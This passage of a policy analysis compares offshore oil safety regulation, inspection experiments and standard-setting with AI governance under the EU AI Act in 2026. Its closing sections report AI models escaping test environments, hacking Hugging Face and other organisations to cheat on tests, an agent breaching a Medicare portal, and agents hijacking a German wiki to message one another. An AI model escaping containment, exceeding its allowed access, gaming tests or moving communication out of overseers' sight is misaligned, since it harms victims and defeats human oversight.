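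A company can reduce injuries, for example by getting people to hold the handrail, without controlling major hazards such as corroded pipes. BP's record illustrates this. The company said its rates of injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. According to the National Commission, during the same period a corroded gas line burst on one of its North Sea platforms, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and a pipeline leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil in Alaska. Investigators of the refinery explosion found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded the prevention of personal injuries instead of the control of major hazards.

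A low injury rate can also mean that people are not reporting injuries. The environmental group Oceana (2019) noted that at the time of Macondo, the American offshore industry had the highest reported death rate among its international peers but the fewest reported injuries. Under-reporting would explain this, because a death is much harder to hide than a broken finger. In a survey of the Deepwater Horizon's crew weeks before the blowout, 46% of respondents felt some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

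Norway has the opposite pattern, with few deaths and many severe injuries. Norwegian companies may report severe injuries more fully or define them more broadly, or Norway may really have more of them. Vinnem was unsure whether all the countries defined a severe injury the same way.

Gas leaks, losses of well control and failed safety valves are better indicators, because they are steps on the way to a major accident. Norway has about three incidents a month that could become major accidents if several safeguards failed together. The number of these incidents fell clearly between 2005 and 2013, then stayed almost level until 2021. Norway's Office of the Auditor General found that the regulator had only a limited effect on companies during some of those later years. The lack of further decline is consistent with that finding but does not prove it, since the number might have risen without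 the regulator.

Companies also fail to report some of these incidents. American companies must report failures of certain valves that shut off the flow of oil and gas. The National Academies cite government estimates that companies left out almost 35% of these failures in 2019 and more than 41% in 2020. Government statisticians found the missing failures partly through inspectors' records of violations. A regulator that wants to use near misses to judge safety therefore needs inspectors who can find the ones that companies leave out. The IRF table has no American figures for gas releases, so researchers cannot use it to compare the United States, the largest mainly prescriptive regime, with the others on one of the most relevant measures.

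### Random inspections in California

Experiments avoid many of these problems. If inspectors visit randomly chosen workplaces, the inspected and uninspected ones should be alike on average in their age, owners and attitudes to safety. A later difference in injuries is then probably due to the inspections.

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the researchers had found no harm to employment, wages, sales or company survival.

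This is good evidence that an ordinary inspection can make an ordinary workplace safer. The study measures the effect of the whole visit, including any fines and any extra attention from managers after meeting an inspector, so it does not show which part worked. It also does not compare types of rule or more and less skilled inspectors. Harvard's summary (2012), published under the same title, describes the companies as single-plant firms, which are quite unlike an international oil company with its own safety department.

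The same method would not work for disasters. If one offshore installation in 2,000 had a major accident each year, researchers could expect about one accident over five years among 409 inspected installations and one among 409 others. That would be too few to detect a 9.4% reduction.

The California result need not conflict with Lord Cullen's finding that inspections of Piper Alpha were of little use as a test of safety. Cullen was criticising inspections as a way to judge a whole platform, while the California researchers measured whether injuries fell after inspections. An inspector can persuade an employer to put a guard on a saw without learning whether the company's management is sound.

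### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many factories have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many violations may not get hired again.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

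Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories.

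Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so they did not need more training to produce honest reports. The experiment isolates the effect of auditors' incentives, but it cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work.

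This is a reason to read the accident inquiries carefully. An investigator may blame an official's approval of a bad plan on a lack of knowledge, but the records would look much the same if the official had known better and had reasons to keep quiet. There was evidence of both problems at Montara. Marozzi misunderstood some of the tests, and he also admitted that the department might have become lax.

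Proposals to pay testers of AI models from a common fund rely on the same idea as the Gujarat experiment. But in Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same chimney again to check whether the auditor's reading was roughly right. AI testing often lacks such a check. If two experts disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, a third can offer another opinion, but no measurement is available to settle the question.

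### Where extra inspections go

The same research team then tested whether the regulator in Gujarat simply needed to inspect more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 960 factories in which the team doubled the inspection rate for about half of them, chosen at random.

The extra inspections increased compliance only slightly. The researchers think this was because random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials used their own judgement, they inspected half of the factories less than once a year, but might inspect the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year.

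The researchers fitted a mathematical model of the regulator's decisions to the results to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing them at random. They estimated that inspections targeted by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had little effect. Their estimates also suggested that officials had poor information about who was polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce pollution further.

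Random inspections worked better in California than in Gujarat, perhaps because the problems inspectors found in California were cheaper to fix. A small employer can often remove a hazard once someone points it out, but a factory may have to buy and run expensive equipment to meet a pollution limit. It has little reason to do so if the regulator saves its serious penalties for the worst offenders. The studies also measured different outcomes: injuries in California and pollution in Gujarat.

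The Gujarat results also help explain why more inspectors might not have prevented some of the offshore failures. Extra visits do little if they are superficial, as at Piper Alpha, or if the regulator rarely acts on the breaches it finds, as in Norway. But targeting inspections helped in Gujarat, which suggests that the Norwegian regulator used its staff sensibly when it watched Goliat more closely than other sites.

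### The experiment nobody ran

None of these three experiments varied how much the inspectors or auditors knew. Targeting comes closest, because officials needed some knowledge of the factories to guess which polluted most. But that takes a different skill from judging whether a new well design or an argument about an AI model is sound.

A regulator could test that skill directly by planting serious flaws in some safety cases and giving the same set of cases to reviewers with different amounts of training. The set should also include sound cases, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. If the weaker reviewers caught 30% of the flaws and the stronger ones 90%, as in the earlier illustration, they would find about 6 and 18 of 20 planted flaws. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, and the regulator would not have to wait decades for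 an accident.

The test would cover only the kinds of mistake that the people planting them already understood. That would include many mistakes on offshore wells, since the errors at Montara were basic, but fewer in frontier AI, because developers and regulators are still finding out how the models can fail.

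## Who writes and checks the technical detail behind the goals

A regulator that cannot judge a company's method can check whether the company followed a recognised standard. The law sets a goal, such as keeping oil and gas inside the well, and a technical standard describes an accepted way to meet it, such as keeping two tested barriers in place. A company may usually choose another method, but it must then show that this method is as good. Most companies therefore follow the standard, and following it becomes the practical test of whether they have obeyed the law.

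Checking against a standard makes an inspector's job easier, but it leaves the hard judgement to the people who wrote the standard, many of whom work for the companies that have to follow it.

### The American Petroleum Institute

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association and lobby, published its first standard in 1924, on drill pipe threads. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) counts nearly 700 API standards and recommended practices since then, many of which governments have written into their regulations. A common thread benefits everyone because it lets pipe from different manufacturers fit together. Safety standards are more contentious because a stricter one can cost some members money.

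In 1991 MMS, then the American offshore regulator, began work on a rule requiring offshore companies to run safety management programmes. API asked it to wait while API wrote a standard. MMS agreed and helped draft the standard, which API published in 1993 as voluntary guidance called Recommended Practice 75. When MMS tried again to make such programmes compulsory, in 2006 and 2009, API objected that the industry had an admirable safety record and that companies could adapt voluntary programmes to their own cultures. It also argued that a detailed plan on paper would not ensure better performance. This last point seems fair, because platforms in Britain decayed even though they had accepted safety cases.

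After the Macondo blowout, the government made the programmes compulsory through the SEMS rule of October 2010. Most of the rule's content came from API's Recommended Practice 75, although API had opposed a mandatory rule for almost 20 years.

MMS had borrowed API's wording in its rules dozens of times before. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure* summarises an investigation by the reporters Juliet Eilperin and Scott Higham into one such rule, on controlling undersea pressure in deepwater drilling. MMS completed the rule two weeks after the blowout. The rule had received two favourable public comments, from an industry group and from BP.

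The National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon accident concluded that the American Petroleum Institute (API) could not be relied on to write drilling safety standards while it was also the industry's main lobbyist. The campaign group Oil Change International reproduces the passage in *Compromised API set for key safety role*. Another of the group's articles, *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, quotes an industry representative who told the Commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach.

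Suppose a committee of ten companies is setting a standard for how often to test a valve. The most careful company tests every week, the next every two weeks, and so on up to ten weeks. Each votes against any standard stricter than its own practice. If a standard needs six votes to pass, the strictest one that can pass is a test every six weeks. If the committee wants near-consensus and requires nine votes, it is a test every nine weeks.

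Companies sometimes want stricter rules for their competitors, because a competitor's carelessness can cost even a careful company a lot of money. The National Commission noted that the government's moratorium after the Macondo blowout shut down every deepwater drilling rig, including those that had nothing to do with the accident.

In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), API's upstream director, Erik Milito, replied that the industry had already acted to improve safety, and that the Commission had cast doubt on a whole industry after reviewing "a single incident". That is a reasonable objection to claims about how common bad practice was, but a weaker answer to the complaint about API's two roles, which did not depend on what happened at Macondo. In *Innovations in Safety Since the 2010 Macondo Incident*, Hopkins (2015) told Congress that she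 was a senior policy adviser at API and was also extensively involved in developing its standards.

Outsiders have had trouble even reading the standards. An American agency can adopt a private document "by reference", which makes it binding without printing it in the regulations. Project On Government Oversight's *Big Oil Rules* reports that when the government proposed to adopt some of API's copyrighted standards this way, it offered to let the public inspect them at an office in Loudoun County, Virginia. When a reporter went there to look at them, the staff did not seem to be expecting anyone.

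### Who audits the American companies

The regulator does not normally audit companies' SEMS programmes itself. Delimatsis and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the staff, money and expertise, or may not have wanted companies to rely on the government to manage their safety. At first companies could use their own employees as auditors. The resulting reports differed so much in method and format that the regulator could not tell how well many of the programmes worked, so in 2013 it began to require independent auditors.

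The National Commission had recommended that the industry set up a safety body separate from API. Instead, API created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 as one of its own units and kept the power to approve the centre's board members and annual plans. In 2015 the regulator made the centre the only organisation that could accredit SEMS auditors. An API unit therefore decides who may audit compliance with a rule based on an API document, and the audited company hires the auditor.

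The audits became more consistent, and they reported problems, with deficiencies making up 47% of the findings in the second round. But in the third round, which covered 52 programmes, more than 60% of the deficiencies fell into the same few areas as before, including hazard analysis and the condition of equipment. Half of all deficiencies arose because companies had not put their written procedures into practice. The auditors had mostly worked through a checklist.

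The regulator can reject a company's plan for correcting deficiencies, order an extra audit or carry one out itself. Delimatsis and colleagues found that it mainly penalized companies for missing paperwork deadlines. In 2013, for example, it ordered five operators to halt work because they had not submitted their audit plans and audits. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned that without independent checks on the quality of the audits, the scheme could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation".

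In 2013 the regulator added four requirements that API's Recommended Practice 75 had not covered, including one giving workers the authority to stop dangerous work.

### Norway's standards

Norway's regulator publishes guidelines that name a standard for many of its goal-setting rules. A company that follows the named standard can normally assume that it complies, and one that uses another method must document that the method is at least as safe. Many of these standards are part of NORSOK, a series that the Norwegian industry began in the 1990s to replace oil companies' separate specifications. The NORSOK standard on well integrity generally calls for two barriers between the reservoir and the surface, much like the minimum that Borthwick recommended for Australia after Montara.

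Industry associations own the series and bear much of the cost, but unions and the regulator also take part in the work. Unions can raise problems that company engineers might overlook, such as a valve that a crew can't reach safely. But unions have fewer specialists to send than the companies do. An oil company working in many countries may also prefer an international standard, over which Norwegian unions have less influence.

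The regulator's presence also creates a difficulty. Officials who helped to write a standard may find it awkward to say later that it is too weak, which is close to NOPSA's reason for staying out of companies' planning meetings. Agreeing on a good standard does not ensure that anyone follows it, either. The two-barrier standard was already in use in 2016, when Equinor's engineers changed their plan for the Troll well without analysing the risk.

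### Britain's certifiers and verifiers

Britain used outside organisations mainly to check offshore installations rather than to write the rules. Regulations made in 1974 required each installation to have a certificate of fitness from a government-approved certifying authority, such as Lloyd's Register. In 1990 these authorities supplied about 250 staff-years of technical work. The Department of Energy then had 60 posts for inspectors, so most of the people checking the engineering worked outside the government.

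A certificate covered the structure and its equipment, but it could not show whether a crew would follow the permit-to-work procedure. Owners could still cite it when asked whether a platform was safe. In the years after Cullen's report, the government replaced certification with independent verification. The owner lists the parts of the installation whose failure could cause a major accident and the parts meant to prevent or limit one, such as fire pumps. An independent and competent person comments on the list, examines those parts and records any reservations. Another examiner reviews the design and condition of wells.

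The owner chooses and pays the verifier, who may even work for the same company if they are independent enough of the people responsible for the equipment. This resembles the arrangement in Gujarat that led auditors to understate pollution, although a British verifier also has a professional reputation to protect. Verifiers were already at work when Key Programme 3 found many offshore installations in poor condition, and the HSE still needed its own specialists to inspect them.

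| | United States | Norway | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the committee? | Mostly company experts, in committees that API runs; officials sometimes take part | Company experts, with unions and the regulator taking part | No single committee; the company picks its standards and a verifier comments on its checks |
| Who pays? | API and its members | Mainly industry associations and companies | The company |
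| Can the regulator reject the standard? | Yes, by not adopting it or by adding requirements | Yes, by leaving it out of the guidelines | Yes, by challenging the company's choice in its safety case or at an inspection |
| How quickly can it change? | Slowly, because a new edition binds nobody until the agency amends its rule | Faster, because the regulator can revise its guidelines without changing the regulation | Fastest, because a company can revise its own checks after consulting the verifier |

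The American method can leave companies following an old document. The 2010 SEMS rule, for example, required them to meet the 2004 edition of Recommended Practice 75.

### Europe's AI standards

The European Union's AI Act relies on standards in a similar way. It sets goals for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These goals include an appropriate level of accuracy and effective human oversight. A company can follow a harmonised standard, and officials will then presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard is harmonised once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested it, reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

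Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a committee called JTC 21 in 2021 to write these standards. According to Euronews (2025), their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. Those bodies appoint the experts who draft the standards, but it is hard to find out who employs the experts. After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, the European Commission (2026) told the EU's ombudsman that it held no official statistics and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

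A 2025 questionnaire suggested that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee, but Corporate Europe Observatory says that large technology companies dominate it. Both could be right if company experts do more of the drafting, or if some of the independent experts are consultants with clients in the industry. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called the lack of public access to minutes and membership a significant issue in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, because harmonised standards form part of EU law. In November she found no maladministration by the Commission, but her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that she asked it to make the process more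 open.

The Commission had resisted applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. It said the rules would exclude companies that build AI systems, and much of the technical knowledge with them. To balance the companies, the EU pays a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups. The money is for standards work in every field, not just AI. The small-business organisation leads the working group that is drafting the AI standards on risk and quality management.

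The Commission can refuse to list a standard. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, did not meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. One reason was that the two documents define "risk" differently. ISO usually defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risk in ISO's sense well and still harm people outside the company.

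A careful reader could find that fault by comparing definitions. It takes more expertise to judge whether a proposed robustness test would catch a dangerous weakness in a model. The Commission says its AI Office and research centre have that expertise, but it says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the law.

### Late standards and a later law

The Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to the blog adamleonsmith, the delays came from the complexity of the subject, the standards organisations' limited resources, and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work.

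In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard as published, with the rest still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The standard therefore covers how a company organises its work, not how accurate its AI system is.

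The missing standards were one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026, through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed those for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had first proposed starting the rules once it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than these two dates. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan for even if the standards are late.

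### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers make. It points developers to a Code of Practice instead. Following the code can help a developer show compliance, but European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity.

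Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on three drafts. Companies could argue with the chairs but not outvote them. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaigners said gave the developers too much influence. The Commission published the final code in July 2025, less than a year after work began.

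The code's safety chapter is for developers of the most powerful models. A developer that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, analyse serious risks, protect its models from misuse and theft, and send the AI Office a report on each model. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also send a first report on each serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

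Most of this is management-based, and the developer defines how much risk is acceptable. The code calls for independent outside evaluators but allows exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment that requires a developer to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must also give the people responsible adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Judging whether a team has enough computing power to find a model's dangerous abilities takes experience of testing for them.

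The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

### American AI standards

American AI standards are largely voluntary. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a framework for managing AI risks. It suggests ways for organisations to identify and measure these risks but sets no pass mark. The agency also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which develops tests and guidelines with companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and it publishes guidance on safety frameworks and model evaluations.

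Voluntary guidance can acquire legal weight, as Recommended Practice 75 did. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the developers agree on those practices among themselves, they will have written some of the criteria for judging their own conduct.

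### Should companies write the standards?

Companies have knowledge that a standards committee would struggle to replace. They are also more likely to adopt a standard they helped to write, and they can sometimes produce one quickly. European standards take six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut this to four years, partly through clearer deadlines, and to clarify when it may use its own specifications as a fallback. Developers can release several generations of models even in four years.

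Adding other members to the committee makes it harder for companies to settle on whatever suits them, but it also slows the work. JTC 21 took more than three years from the Commission's request to produce its first harmonised standard. The Code of Practice suggests that independent chairs can work faster while still hearing from companies, though they only had to write broad commitments, not agree on detailed tests.

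The regulator needs people who can see what a draft leaves out, no matter who writes it. The Minerals Management Service took part in writing the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 75 and was free to reject the institute's wording, but repeatedly adopted it.

Reviewing a standard is also a good use of scarce expert time. Suppose a regulator has 40 weeks of expert time and 20 companies that all follow the same standard. It could spend two weeks on each company's safety case, or 20 weeks on the standard and one week on each case. If the standard contains a serious mistake, all 20 cases will probably repeat it, and reviewers who judge the cases by that standard will accept them all. The second plan gives the experts a better chance of finding the mistake before any company relies on it.

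## The powers and staff of AI regulators in 2026

Experts on frontier AI are scarce in government, and they do not always work for the bodies that hold legal powers. The European Union can demand access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and can fine the developer 3% of its worldwide turnover. But only about 40 people work in the unit that examines the most powerful models. In 2025 Britain had about 90 technical staff studying such models but no power to make a developer change one. The United States has no general law on frontier AI, yet in June 2026 its government made Anthropic withdraw two models.

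### What the EU asks developers to achieve

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
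- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- give the model and its hardware an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The duties to mitigate risks and secure the model are goal-setting. The Act does not specify how low the risk must be or what security is adequate, so an official has to judge both. The duty to evaluate is closer to a management-based rule because it makes the company study its own product. But the Act also requires evaluation methods to reflect the state of the art, and an official can enforce that only by knowing what the state of the art is. Reporting looks easier to check, although people can disagree about which incidents are serious.

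Some duties are easy to check. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that every developer of a general-purpose model, however weak the model, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. An official can see in minutes whether the summary exists. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that the Commission had already pressed developers that had not published one.

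### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Until then, it could use only the models that companies offered it. In May 2026, a Commission spokesman said OpenAI was offering access but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to a report carried by the American radio station KFGO.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

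Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an evaluator's access to a model can include its source code, its weights, the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a conversation. The Commission can ask for everything that the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluation, because the developer could otherwise see which questions the evaluators asked and prepare its next model for them.

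In principle, this could let officials see as much of a model as its developers do. But they would still need to know what to look for, and the engineer who received Montara's drilling reports did not.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. These checks are stricter than the offshore arrangements in which a company picks and pays its own verifier. They may also exclude some of the most experienced testers, because developers are their main customers.

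Under Article 93 the Commission can order a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an emergency it can block a model before opening formal proceedings, if there is already evidence of a breach. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer can respond that it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. An order about one model may therefore leave the company's testing practices unchanged.

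The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, which is enough to matter if officials can recognise a breach and are willing to act on it.

The European Commission says in its official answers on the AI Act that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these are not enough. Norway's offshore regulator similarly prefers to start with dialogue. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes a letter in which campaigners urged the AI Office to use its powers early. One of them, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for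 years. The Commission also had a political reason for caution. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

### Who works at the AI Office

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit at 36 people in late July. Both figures date from before the enforcement powers began, so they probably differ because staff were counted differently.

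A cybersecurity background helps in judging whether a model can break into a network or whether a thief could steal its weights. It helps less with biological weapons or manipulation, risks the unit also has to assess.

At the end of July, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. Forkast describes a drive to recruit 40 contract staff, which would bring the total to about 165. This is probably much the same expansion. The recruits include paralegals, lawyers and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so only some of them will be able to test a model.

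The EU AI Office has been slow to hire. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low tax, while technical staff at the leading companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Applicants needed EU citizenship and waited months for an answer, and some took other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who helps with testing models, closed in December 2024. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, about 20 months later, around the start of August 2026. The office has still attracted some strong people, including researchers from Oxford, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute.

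Transformer puts the AI Office's budget at €46.5 million, which has to cover much more than frontier models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned funding and staff inadequate.

The office buys in some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total for outside specialists to help it analyse risks and build tests. It can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom it appointed in June 2026 for two years. Most are academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and no country may have more than three. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, who helped to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research.

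Besides advising, the panel can send the AI Office an alert about a model if a majority of its members vote to do so. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model or require changes, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control. But its members have other jobs, so they can more easily help the office choose what to investigate than carry out the investigation themselves.

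National authorities, which share enforcement of the Act's other rules, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Soares links to a report that more than 30 developers received one. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but their contents were less simple. He had found the office very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

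Virkkunen later said that the office's requests included questions about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, about outside evaluation, and about how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). These are sensible questions, but a developer can answer all of them in writing, and Norway's experience at Mongstad shows the risk of relying on a company's letter.

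The office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked other organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient. This is a modest sign of competence, since an official who doesn't understand the documents may not notice what is missing.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says the investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, it had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

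### What a regulator learns if the company stays silent

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stan reports that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Days later, Anthropic said its models had got into the systems of three organisations during testing.

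Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a company blog post", according to Gao. However, the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official telling reporters that both companies had told the Commission privately before they told the public. In either account, the Commission relied on the companies for the information.

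Australia's government did not learn until September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

A break-in usually leaves traces on the victim's computers, so a regulator could learn of one from the victim. The Medicare case shows how unreliable this can be, since the system was part of a government scheme and the government still didn't know about the break-in for about three months. A victim that notices an intruder may still not know that it was an AI agent or which company was running it. The developer's logs are the best evidence, but a regulator has to know that something happened before it can ask for the right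 ones.

Outsiders sometimes find the evidence themselves. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. Researchers found the posts because the site was public. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. The Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when it was filed, so outsiders could not tell whether it was late.

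It is also unclear what the company had to report. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit either category neatly. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. That is partly fair, but it does not explain OpenAI's handling of an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a report that the Act required.

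The AI Office now has a secure channel for whistleblowers, who could report incidents that neither victims nor researchers notice. It works only if employees know about these incidents and trust the channel.

### Does the AI Act cover testing before release?

Both of the summer's breaches happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the first real test of the law's limits.

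The case against applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models is that the Act regulates products. It covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, an exemption the European Commission describes in its published answers about the law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

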